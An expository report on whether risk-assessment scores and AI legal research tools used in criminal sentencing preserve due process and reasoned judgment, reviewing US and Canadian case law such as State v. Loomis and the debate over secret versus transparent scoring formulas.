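# Whether AI-assisted sentencing and legal research can preserve due process and reasoned judgment

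## What a fair sentence requires and what the tools do

In AI-assisted sentencing, a judge uses computer-generated predictions or text to help decide how to punish a convicted person. The tools are of two kinds. Risk assessment instruments use statistics to turn facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as rearrest. Legal research assistants, which are newer, use language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in answer to a prompt) to answer legal questions, find authorities, summarise files and draft documents. A human judge still signs the sentence whichever tool the court uses. The dispute is over whether the defendant still gets a fair hearing and whether the judge still makes the decision.

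Most of the law and evidence on AI-assisted sentencing and legal research comes from the United States, and most of the evidence concerns risk scores. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that the empirical work was overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States. Europe's nearest counterpart to the American right to due process is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal.

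### What due process asks of a sentencing court

Due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure, applies more loosely at sentencing than at trial. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a death sentence although the judge had considered the defendant's criminal past without letting him cross-examine anyone about it. The Court held that a sentencing judge may use information that never came up in open court. Congress later passed a similar rule, which sets no limit on what a federal court may consider about a defendant's background, character and conduct. A judge may consider a statistical score under the same rules as a letter from an employer.

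The main limit on this freedom is that the information must be at least roughly true. The authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). Townsend had pleaded guilty to burglary and robbery in Pennsylvania without a lawyer. The judge read out a list of earlier charges, made a joke about a stolen saxophone, and sentenced him to ten to twenty years. But a magistrate had dismissed the saxophone charge, and Townsend had been found not guilty of two others on the list. The Court reversed because the sentence rested on a "foundation so extensively and materially false", which Townsend had no lawyer to help him correct. It did not object to the sentence's length, which was within the statutory limits.

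Justice Jackson, who wrote the opinion, noted that honest judges sometimes get facts wrong, and that a mistaken judgment may still satisfy due process if it follows a diligent search for the truth. Relying on a risk score therefore looks a lot like Townsend's case when the score is based on a false entry in the criminal record. The resemblance looks much weaker when the entries are correct but the formula predicts poorly, since nobody has told the judge anything untrue about the defendant's past.

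A defendant must also get the chance to answer the information used to sentence him. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) a jury had advised life imprisonment for a man who killed his wife. The trial judge ordered a presentence report (a probation officer's account of the offence and the offender), part of which the lawyers never saw, and then sentenced the man to death. The U.S. Supreme Court threw the sentence out because it rested in part on information that the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain". Florida had argued that informants need confidentiality, that disclosure causes delay and can disrupt rehabilitation, and that judges can be trusted with secret material. Justice Stevens replied that promises of secrecy let in rumour and gossip, and that a judge who wants to avoid delay can simply disregard whatever the parties dispute. He thought the argument for trusting judges wrongly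 assumed that they don't need defence counsel's help to work out what the facts mean. He added that even if there were a good reason to withhold part of a report, the full report would have to be in the record for the appeal court.

*Gardner* is weaker authority than it sounds. Only two other justices joined the Stevens opinion, which relied heavily on the view that the death penalty is different in kind from other punishments. The opinion also did not overrule *Williams*, partly because the judge in that case had described the damaging facts aloud in court. In *State v. Loomis*, its 2016 ruling on a proprietary risk score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to confront questions such as how much of *Gardner* applies to a prison term and a secret formula.

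A fair sentence also requires the judge to sentence a person and not a category. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Concepcion v. United States* (2022) describes a tradition as old as the republic in which the judge considers the whole person "as an individual". This is more a principle of sentencing law than a settled constitutional right, but defendants who object to risk scores constantly rely on it. *Pepper v. United States* (2011) shows the principle in practice. When a court first sentenced Jason Pepper for a methamphetamine conspiracy, he was an unemployed addict who sold drugs and was estranged from his father. By his second resentencing he had been clean for nearly five years, was attending college, had married, and was in line for promotion at work. The Court held that a judge resentencing him could take all of this into account, in part because it bore on the likelihood of future crime,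 which the Court called a central factor. A risk score built only from past arrests would hardly have changed over those years, and one that counted employment would have changed somewhat. Neither would have included much of what the witnesses told the court about him.

### Reasoned judgment

Finally, the judge must give reasons. Federal law requires a sentencing judge to state them in open court, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rita v. United States* (2007) is the leading case on how much explanation is enough. Under *Rita*, the explanation can be short, particularly when the judge just applies the sentencing guidelines, but it has to satisfy an appeal court that the judge considered the parties' arguments and had "a reasoned basis for exercising his own legal decision making authority".

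"His own" is the important part. Reasoned judgment, as this report uses the term from here on, means a decision reached by the judge's own weighing of facts and law, with reasons that people can read and appeal. Criminal Legal News' *Second Circuit*, a report on a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, lists who needs those reasons: the defendant, who learns why he is going to prison; the appeal court, which has something to review; the public; and the prison and probation staff who have to plan for him. *Rita* ties public trust in judges to giving such reasons.

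The standard is not very demanding, though. The same appeals court accepts that a judge can meet the duty by adopting the presentence report in open court, so someone else may have written the explanation. If the report contains a risk score, the judge adopts that too.

A judgment can fail this test even when the sentence is right. Suppose two judges each give a burglar three years. The first has read the file, heard both lawyers, and concluded that a long criminal record outweighs recent employment. The second saw "high risk" on a form, picked three years, and then recited the usual factors. In the second case, the burglar's lawyer cannot challenge the actual reasoning on appeal, because the stated reasons did not produce the sentence. No one can tell whether the second judge would have noticed if the form had been wrong, either. The Court reasoned similarly in *Townsend*, where it reversed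 even though it conceded that a lawyer might not have changed the sentence.

A judge who weighs everything honestly can still impose a bad sentence. Even good accuracy figures for a tool cannot show whether a judge who used it exercised judgment.

### Release before trial and sentence after conviction

Judges use risk scores for two decisions that are easy to confuse. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release or detain a person whom no court has convicted of the charge. The judge mostly wants to know whether the person will come back to court and stay out of trouble until trial, and in some places the law allows the judge to consider only those risks. At sentencing, which follows conviction, the risk of future crime matters, as *Pepper* made clear, but so do deserved punishment, deterrence and the gravity of the offense.

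Predicting risk therefore answers most of the pretrial question but only part of the sentencing question. A judge who detains an accused person whom a good instrument rates as low risk may well have made a mistake, but a judge who imprisons a convicted low-risk offender may not have, because the offence was serious. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to this as a standing difficulty for research that compares judges with algorithms, because researchers cannot infer a judge's estimate of risk from a sentence that also reflects retribution. It is also a reason for caution when people use findings about bail in arguments about prison terms, which they often do because much of the best research is on bail.

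The pretrial stage has its own due process problems. In *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, MacKenzie (2026), a retired judge writing for the American Bar Association's criminal justice magazine, reads the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *United States v. Salerno* as requiring strong safeguards before a court detains anyone awaiting trial. On this reading, a risk score can be one factor among many but never the deciding one.

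### How a risk score reaches the judge

Four instruments come up again and again in the research:

- The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) serves pretrial decisions.
- The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) serves sentencing and probation. Besides estimating the chance of reoffending, it identifies "needs", meaning circumstances that treatment or supervision might change.
- COMPAS, a commercial product whose full name is Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates both reoffending and failure to appear in court, and it turns up at both stages.
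- Virginia's nonviolent offender instrument, which the state introduced in 2003, serves sentencing. It picks out lower-risk offenders whom the judge might divert from prison or jail. Virginia also has a separate pretrial instrument with a confusingly similar name.

These tools are common. The University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in its atlas of AI in criminal justice, reports that all fifty states use some form of risk assessment before trial. It also reports that use at sentencing is widespread and that the choice of tool varies a lot by locality.

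They are also simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. Most are weighted sums. The instrument takes a handful of facts about a person, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (wₙ × xₙ)

Each x is a fact, such as the number of earlier convictions, and each w is the number of points that fact carries. Suppose a pending charge is worth one point, a past missed court date two, and being under 23 two. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and no missed dates then scores three. The PSA has nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers appear to have got the weights from logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The LSI-R dates from the 1990s and came from clinical psychology,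 as a systematic replacement for a clinician's impression. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, publishes little about how the tool works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar additive form.

Machine learning, in which a computer searches for the formula that best fits past data, is rare among these tools. The two reviewers found just one working example, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. One likely explanation is that machine learning helps most with rich material like images or text, while a risk instrument typically uses little beyond age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. So when a defendant cannot see how COMPAS produced his score, the obstacle is mostly commercial secrecy, since the arithmetic would probably fit on a page.

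To prepare a risk score for the judge, a probation officer interviews the offender after conviction, collects the criminal record, and enters the answers into a risk assessment instrument. The score corresponds to a probability, say a 35% chance of rearrest within a set period, which the instrument converts into a label such as "medium" or "high". Somebody chose where "high" begins before the defendant's case existed, and no statistical test can determine that cutoff, because it depends on how many people one is willing to label wrongly to catch one more who will reoffend.

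The score then goes into the presentence report. In federal courts, the Rules of Criminal Procedure's *Rule 32* requires the report to cover programmes available outside prison and any other information the court requires, which is broad enough to include a score. The report must leave out sources who spoke on a promise of confidentiality, which excludes some of the material that caused problems in *Gardner*. Under the U.S. Courts' *Rule 32*, the defendant, the defence lawyer and the prosecutor get the report at least 35 days before the hearing and have 14 days to object in writing. However, a federal court may direct the officer to show the recommended sentence only to the court. States have their own versions of the rule.

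This procedure is better at catching wrong facts about a defendant than wrong weights in the scoring formula. When the judge in *Townsend* brought up a paint-shop robbery, Townsend answered that it was his brother. A timely written objection like his can correct an input to the score. But to argue that each earlier burglary should add one point instead of two, a defendant needs the formula, data on past offenders, and usually a paid expert.

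At the hearing, the lawyers argue, then the judge imposes the sentence and states the reasons, with or without mentioning the score. The judge is free to override the tool's recommendation, but the common worry is that judges won't because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without properly weighing other evidence. MacKenzie warns that people treat computer output as inherently authoritative, though he offers this as an experienced judge's observation and cites no measurement of judges. Researchers have tested this claim. It is just as possible that judges ignore advice that would have improved their decisions.

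### From a question in chambers to a draft order

A legal research assistant's output reaches the judge by a shorter and more private route. Suppose a judge has to decide whether an old out-of-state conviction counts under a repeat-offender law. A law clerk types the question into the assistant, which typically fetches cases and statutes and has a language model write an answer from them. The clerk reads the answer, may check the citations, and uses it in a bench memo, the internal briefing that prepares a judge for a case. Someone may then ask the same tool to draft an order, which the judge edits and signs.

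The University of Oxford's atlas describes Learned Hand, an AI product that writes bench memos for judges, summarises the parties' briefs, links to the sources they cite, and flags places where a lawyer has misrepresented the facts. Its chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, argues that judges are overwhelmed and that general-purpose tools hallucinate (state false things as fact, such as an invented case) too much to help them. Klapper has a commercial interest in this argument, and the atlas reports no test of how well Learned Hand works. It describes courts' overall use of AI as being at an early stage as of March 2026.

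A judge can also receive machine-written text without using such a tool, because lawyers use them too. The public defender's office in Miami-Dade County, Florida, gave 100 of its lawyers access to an AI research assistant called CoCounsel, and prosecutors use similar products to summarise precedents and draft motions.

The rule that gives the defence 35 days with the probation officer's presentence report doesn't cover an AI assistant's memo that stays in chambers, so a defendant may never learn that the tool played a part. While a risk score supplies one contested prediction, an assistant can draft the reasons for the decision, which an appeal court later reads as evidence that the judge thought the matter through. A machine draft makes those reasons weaker evidence that anyone did, though it doesn't prove that no one did, since judges have long signed drafts that their clerks wrote.

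Researchers have studied risk scores more than tools for legal research and drafting. They can check a risk score against arrest records, though imperfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left legal research and drafting out of their review, and they observe that the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. We can therefore learn very little from decades of studies on weighted-sum risk scores about what happens when a judge reads a fluent memo that may be wrong.

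## Court rulings on risk scores at sentencing

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. In early 2013 the state charged Eric Loomis with five crimes, claiming that he had driven the car. According to the court, Loomis denied any role in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state dismissed the other three charges but had them "read in", so the judge could count them towards a higher sentence, up to the maximum of seventeen and a half years for the two crimes Loomis had admitted.

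The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which scored Loomis from one to ten on pretrial risk, general recidivism (reoffending of any kind) and violent recidivism. He was high risk on all three. The report cautioned that risk scores are not meant for deciding how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in setting the sentence.

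Judge Scott Horne said he used the risk scores in sentencing Loomis. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools all suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

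Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was the wrong tool for decisions about prison, and that a judge couldn't know whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request, saying that he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. Loomis appealed.

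### Secrecy, group statistics and gender

Loomis's main complaint was that Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, treated the COMPAS formula as a trade secret, including how much each factor counted. He compared this to *Gardner*, where the judge had relied on pages that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court called the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as Judge Horne. The assessment also listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about Loomis's criminal history. One recorded twelve earlier arrests, and another four new charges or arrests while on probation. Loomis could check these entries and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

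The court accepted that he had a right to accurate information whether or not his case was like *Gardner*, and it found the evidence on COMPAS's accuracy mixed. New York had tested COMPAS and was satisfied with it. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among that state's offenders. A 2010 study there found the tool reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. The court also mentioned an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, disputed by Northpointe, that found COMPAS more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk. It decided that these doubts justified warning judges about COMPAS but not banning it.

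Loomis also argued that a score built from group statistics denied him an individual sentence. The court largely agreed with him on the facts. COMPAS compares a person with groups of similar offenders, and Northpointe's guide states that it does not make predictions about individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never been violent. The court said that making such a score the determinative factor in a sentence would raise due process problems. But it held that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge more information and so helps tailor the sentence to the person. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use the same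 kind of discretion.

Because the COMPAS formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. The court thought the difference did not matter. It reasoned that men reoffend more than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both, and that using gender to improve accuracy did not violate due process. This reasoning is a little odd, because the court held that gender made the scores more accurate without knowing how the formula used it. The court also found that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Loomis made no claim under the equal protection clause, the constitutional guarantee against discriminatory treatment, so the court did not rule on that question.

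### The conditions and the concurrences

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with conditions. A judge may consider a score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, when assessing whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective, and when setting the terms of probation. A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the score can't be the determinative factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

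These rules are hard to apply together. For a defendant like Loomis, ruling out probation meant prison, so deciding whether he could be safely supervised in the community was nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison him. The court avoided this problem by relying on the word "determinative". It found that the scores had not been determinative because Horne had listed them among several reasons for ruling out probation.

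Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now set out these limits in writing. It should also warn the judge of the following:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
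- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a check against Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- The corrections department was the intended user, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update this list as research came in. Horne had seen none of the five warnings when he sentenced Loomis, but the court upheld the sentence because he had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

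No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but relying on one for the sentence would violate due process. A transcript may not show which the judge did. Horne's remarks at the sentencing hearing, for example, would fit either word.

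Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, would also have required judges who consider a risk score to reason meaningfully on the record about the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. She saw this as part of a judge's ordinary duty to explain a sentence, and thought it would give appeal courts a record to review. She cited studies that disagreed about whether COMPAS predicts reoffending, and thought judges should have to show that they knew of this dispute.

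Abrahamson also described how little her court had understood about COMPAS. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court declined without giving a reason. Abrahamson called this a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which was not a ruling on the merits. *Loomis* therefore binds Wisconsin courts, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

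### Testing the holding

The court's answer on secrecy is weaker than it looks, because Loomis could have proved an error on the form but not that it mattered. Suppose the form had recorded twelve arrests when the true number was nine. Without the weights, nobody outside the company can tell whether correcting the number would move a defendant from high risk to medium or leave him where he was. That is a handicap under *Townsend*, which is about information that is *materially* false. If every entry was correct, Loomis could dispute only the weights, which he could not see. Justice Stevens wrote in *Gardner* that judges need defence counsel's help to work out what the facts mean. On Abrahamson's account of the oral argument, neither side's lawyer could give much help with COMPAS.

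The court relied just as heavily on Horne's statement that the sentence would have been the same. His statement has some support, since he had given other reasons at the original hearing, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the concession shows only that the other reasons were enough to justify six years, not that Horne would have chosen six years without seeing the bar chart. Horne was also describing his own thinking after the defence had accused him of an error. He may well have been right, but neither he nor an appeal court could rerun the hearing without the chart to check.

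The court's reasoning also makes a sentence safest on appeal when the judge says the risk score made no difference, which is when there was the least reason to use one.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment, *State v. Loomis*, criticizes the written warnings. A judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" about race doesn't learn which studies those are or how serious the problem is. The same warning could apply to a good tool with a small flaw or to one that barely works, so the judge can't tell whether to treat a score of eight as a seven, a five, or nothing at all. The comment adds that judges cannot find this out themselves, because the method is secret and there are few independent studies. Meanwhile, several states require risk assessments at sentencing and professional bodies endorse them, which suggests to judges that the tools are reliable. The comment concedes that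 judges might also discount the scores too much and so fail to identify low-risk offenders. It would prefer courts to exclude instruments with secret methods, or to restrict them until more studies are available.

Abrahamson's requirement would not close this gap either, since a judge can't discuss strengths and weaknesses that nobody has disclosed. But it would at least make the gap visible, and a judge who had to write "I do not know how this score was calculated" might think harder before mentioning the score.

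The majority's best reply is that judges without a score would rely on hunches. Judges were predicting reoffending long before COMPAS, and defendants can't see how much weight a judge gives to a patchy work history or a sullen answer. The court quoted its own earlier warning against conclusions about human nature "that seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". A printed score gives defence counsel something to challenge, and since *Williams* sentencing judges have been free to consider much less rigorous evidence. On this view, the warnings only need to keep judges from treating a score as decisive, without specifying how far to discount it, because the sentence must be justified on other grounds anyway.

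This argument is a good answer to the claim that due process forbids a judge to see the score at all, but a weaker reason to think that judges will use the score sensibly. A number from one to ten in an official report may influence a judge more than a hunch would, and the other grounds for the sentence protect the defendant only if the judge actually relied on them.

*Loomis* establishes how Wisconsin judges may use risk scores, but it is not evidence that they comply. An appeal court works from a transcript, which can look the same whether or not the score decided the sentence, as with the two judges who each gave a burglar three years. Finding out how often scores decide sentences requires experiments, interviews or sentencing data.

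### Indiana's limit on the length of a sentence

Part of Wisconsin's rule came from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, who was about twenty, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He had scored 41 on the LSI-R, in the high-risk category, and a separate questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

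The transcript of one of those remarks has so little punctuation that the Indiana Supreme Court couldn't tell whether the judge was citing the scores as proof that Malenchik was likely to reoffend or only as grounds for treatment. The court upheld the sentence without settling this. It found that Malenchik's criminal record, his dishonesty and the fact that he had committed the crime while on probation supported the sentence independently of the scores.

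The court held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that judges should not use it to set the overall length of a sentence. They may use it to decide how the offender serves the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or what treatment to order. The LSI-R's manual similarly states that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

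In other respects Indiana's judges were much more favourable to risk scores than Wisconsin's. They thought research had already shown that the LSI-R was reliable, encouraged trial courts to use such tools, and required no written warnings. Malenchik objected that defence lawyers did not get the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court replied that defendants receive the presentence report and can dispute the results in it. That offers little protection with the LSI-R, because part of the score depends on the probation officer's impressions. The officer grades many items, including the offender's friends, attitudes and use of time, on a scale from "no need for improvement" to "a very clear and strong need for improvement". Without the sheets, a defendant may not be able to check even the inputs, which was the one safeguard Loomis had.

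On the same day, the court applied its rule in *J.S. v. State* (2010). According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have counted his relatively low LSI-R result in his favour. The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* reports that his eight-year sentence stood. So in Indiana a score does not count as a reason to shorten or lengthen a sentence, though a low score can be a reason to suspend part of it. Because a suspended year is spent outside prison, an offender can find it hard to see the difference between the length of a sentence and the manner of serving it.

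### Iowa and the problem of objecting in time

In December 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected *Loomis* in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018). Guise had kicked down his ex-girlfriend's door despite an order to stay away from her, and pleaded guilty to burglary. Under the plea agreement, the state recommended a suspended ten-year sentence with probation. Guise broke the conditions of his release while awaiting sentence. The presentence report gave the result of a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised in a single sentence, which recommended intensive supervision. The trial judge told Guise that his risk level called for intensive supervision and gave this as a reason for rejecting the plea agreement. The judge seems to have treated a recommendation about supervision as a reason for prison, and sentenced Guise to up to ten years.

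The state's intermediate appeal court reversed the sentence because no legislation authorised the use of the tool at sentencing. The Iowa Supreme Court restored it on procedural grounds. Guise had not argued that the tool lacked legislative authorisation, and he had not objected to the score at sentencing, so he could not raise due process for the first time on appeal. The court also could not decide whether his lawyer had been incompetent in staying silent, because the record contained almost nothing about the tool. Guise would have to pursue that claim in a separate case. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) noted that two companion cases ended the same way.

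Justice Appel agreed with the result but wrote separately on how hard it would be to object properly. Iowa law bars a sentencing judge from considering arrests that did not lead to conviction. Nobody in the case knew whether the Iowa Risk Revised counted such arrests, and if it did, forbidden information was coming in "the back door". (The COMPAS form in *Loomis* did include questions about arrests.) Guise's presentence report had reached the court six days before the hearing. Appel thought that a few days might be enough to remind a judge of a tool's limits, but not to challenge its reliability. That would probably take an expert and, for a poor defendant, the court's approval to hire one. The state would then want its own expert, and the hearing would be delayed by weeks. A defendant who was in jail and hoping for probation would have to spend those weeks in jail to pursue the challenge.

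Appel went further than *Loomis*. He concluded that if the state wants a court to rely on a risk score, the defendant must get an adequate opportunity to challenge it, and that otherwise the court should not use it. He accepted that sentencing by gut feeling can reveal more about the judge than about the defendant, and that a well-designed risk assessment tool might act as a check. But no other justice joined his opinion, so it is not law in Iowa.

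In March 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals again favoured the use of risk assessments when it upheld Ryan Allen's sentence, according to a summary by the Iowa Judicial Branch (2025). Allen complained that the tool had counted his unemployment before prison even though he now had a job inside. The court found that the judge had properly exercised discretion in considering the assessment. Allen's complaint has something in common with *Pepper*, but that ruling only lets a judge hear about a defendant's progress since his first sentencing. It does not obviously stop the judge from also considering a tool that leaves that progress out. Allen made three other arguments but, like Guise, had failed to preserve them for appeal.

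### A duty to test the tool

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada required the government to find out whether its assessment tools work. The case concerned prison management, not sentencing, and the court decided it under a statute. Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent over thirty years in federal custody. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they were valid for Indigenous people.

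The statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about an offender is as accurate as possible. The judges disagreed about whether a test score counts as information. Two thought the word covered facts such as age, criminal record and behaviour in prison, so the service only had to record the scores correctly. The other seven held that it covered the scores themselves, so the service had to take reasonable steps to check that the tools worked on Indigenous prisoners. The service had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without doing the research. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada* recounts that the service told Ewert in 2005 that it would review its tools. Two courts relied on that review in dismissing his earlier case, but the service never completed the research.

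The disagreement among the Canadian judges resembles the one in *Loomis*. Under the narrower reading of the statute, a prisoner can have the entries in his file corrected, which is roughly what Wisconsin offered Loomis. Under the majority's reading, the agency, which has the data and the money, must also check the instrument. Wisconsin's court also knew that nobody had validated COMPAS on the local population, but it treated this as something to warn judges about, while Canada's court treated a similar failure as a breach of the law.

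*Ewert* would be of limited use to an American defendant, however. All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. He had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and he could prove that using them was arbitrary only by showing that they had no rational connection to the government's aims. Someone in Loomis's position would need a statute like Canada's, not just a constitutional right to fair procedure. Ewert won only a declaration that the prison service had broken the law. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision the service had made about him.

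## Arguments about secrecy, individual treatment and the duty to give reasons

An appeal court can find a practice lawful without deciding that it is wise. Critics and defenders of risk scores and machine-written drafts mostly argue about four claims: that defendants can't contest a secret formula, that using a score punishes them for what other people did, that judges are erratic without scores, and that reasons written by a machine aren't the judge's own.

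### Contesting a secret formula

The best-known statement of the secrecy objection comes from the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*. Her article also covers DNA software and police surveillance tools. Applied to sentencing, the argument runs:

1. A defendant has a right to contest the information behind his sentence.
2. To contest a risk score, he has to know how much each fact about him counted.
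3. The company that sells the tool keeps those weights secret.
4. So the court should either get him the weights or do without the score.

The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* in effect rejected the second premise, because it thought it was enough that Loomis could check his answers. A parole case described by Wexler in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) suggests that it is not enough. Glenn Rodríguez had served 26 years of a sentence for a murder he committed at sixteen, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. New York's parole board denied him parole in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. An evaluator had ticked "yes" when asked whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues.

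Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong but not whether it affected his score. He found out by comparing forms with other prisoners, one of whose scores had dropped from 8 to 1 after staff changed the same answer. A prison official then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody reran the assessment. The board released him at his next hearing with the high score still on file, so the score may not have been what kept him in prison. Few defendants awaiting sentence could investigate a score as he did.

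Wexler proposes a modest remedy, in which the company would show the formula to the defence under a protective order. Such an order limits who may see the information and lets the judge punish anyone who leaks it. Judges routinely order this kind of disclosure in civil cases. One even ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its recipe, though the company chose to concede some disputed facts instead.

R Street's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* summarises the usual case against compulsory disclosure, which is that it would undermine trade secrets and competition and achieve little because machine learning systems are opaque anyway. The opacity argument hardly applies to a tool that computes a weighted sum. As for trade secrets and competition, the maker of STRmix, a DNA program, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order, and in 2017 it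 claimed 54% of the American market.

The company behind COMPAS has also said that every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reply that "the agency" does not include the defendant being scored. If the company is right, Wisconsin's corrections department could have looked up the weights that Loomis and his judge never saw.

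Courts disagree about secrecy in other criminal software. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes a federal judge who ordered New York City to disclose the code of its DNA program. The city stopped using the program after doubts about its accuracy emerged. A Pennsylvania appeal court refused to let independent scientists review a similar product because the company couldn't sell it if it were available free. New York's highest court accepted the developer's own studies and expected the defence to show a particular need for access. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of a facial recognition system and its database. Legislatures can also settle the matter. MacKenzie cites a 2019 Idaho statute that requires disclosure of an algorithm's logic and data.

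### The open-model reply

The strongest reply to Wexler is that nobody needs a secret formula. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a model that a computer found by searching for the best short list of rules:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- If not, but the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
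- If not, but the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The secrecy objection therefore applies to the tool a state bought, not to scoring itself. States have a choice of tools. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) reports that some states built their own for parole decisions, some use transparent arithmetic, and some buy commercial products. Garrett and Rudin would require the government to justify any tool that lawyers and judges can't fully understand.

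Simple models also leave less room for clerical error. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 3% of scores from a model that uses only three facts will rest on at least one mistake, compared with about 23% for COMPAS's violence score, which Rudin and her colleagues later accepted uses at most 26 items. Rudin's earlier calculation, that more than half of 130-question assessments would contain a mistake at that rate, overstates the problem for COMPAS. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the tool's 137 items measure needs and do not enter the risk score.

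An open formula would also help the judge. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge needs to know what a score of eight already includes to decide how far a completed drug programme should offset it. Without that knowledge, Rudin and colleagues think, the judge will probably either ignore the score or accept it more or less as printed. If the judge accepts it, the decision rests largely on a formula that nobody in the courtroom understands.

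The open-model reply supports the use of scoring, but not of COMPAS. If a state can get the same accuracy from a formula short enough to print on a card, it has little excuse for denying a defendant the weights. However, the comparison comes from one Florida county, and two models with equal error rates can still give different predictions for the same person. Publishing a formula also won't give someone like Guise the time or money to hire an expert, although he might not need one to criticise a four-line formula.

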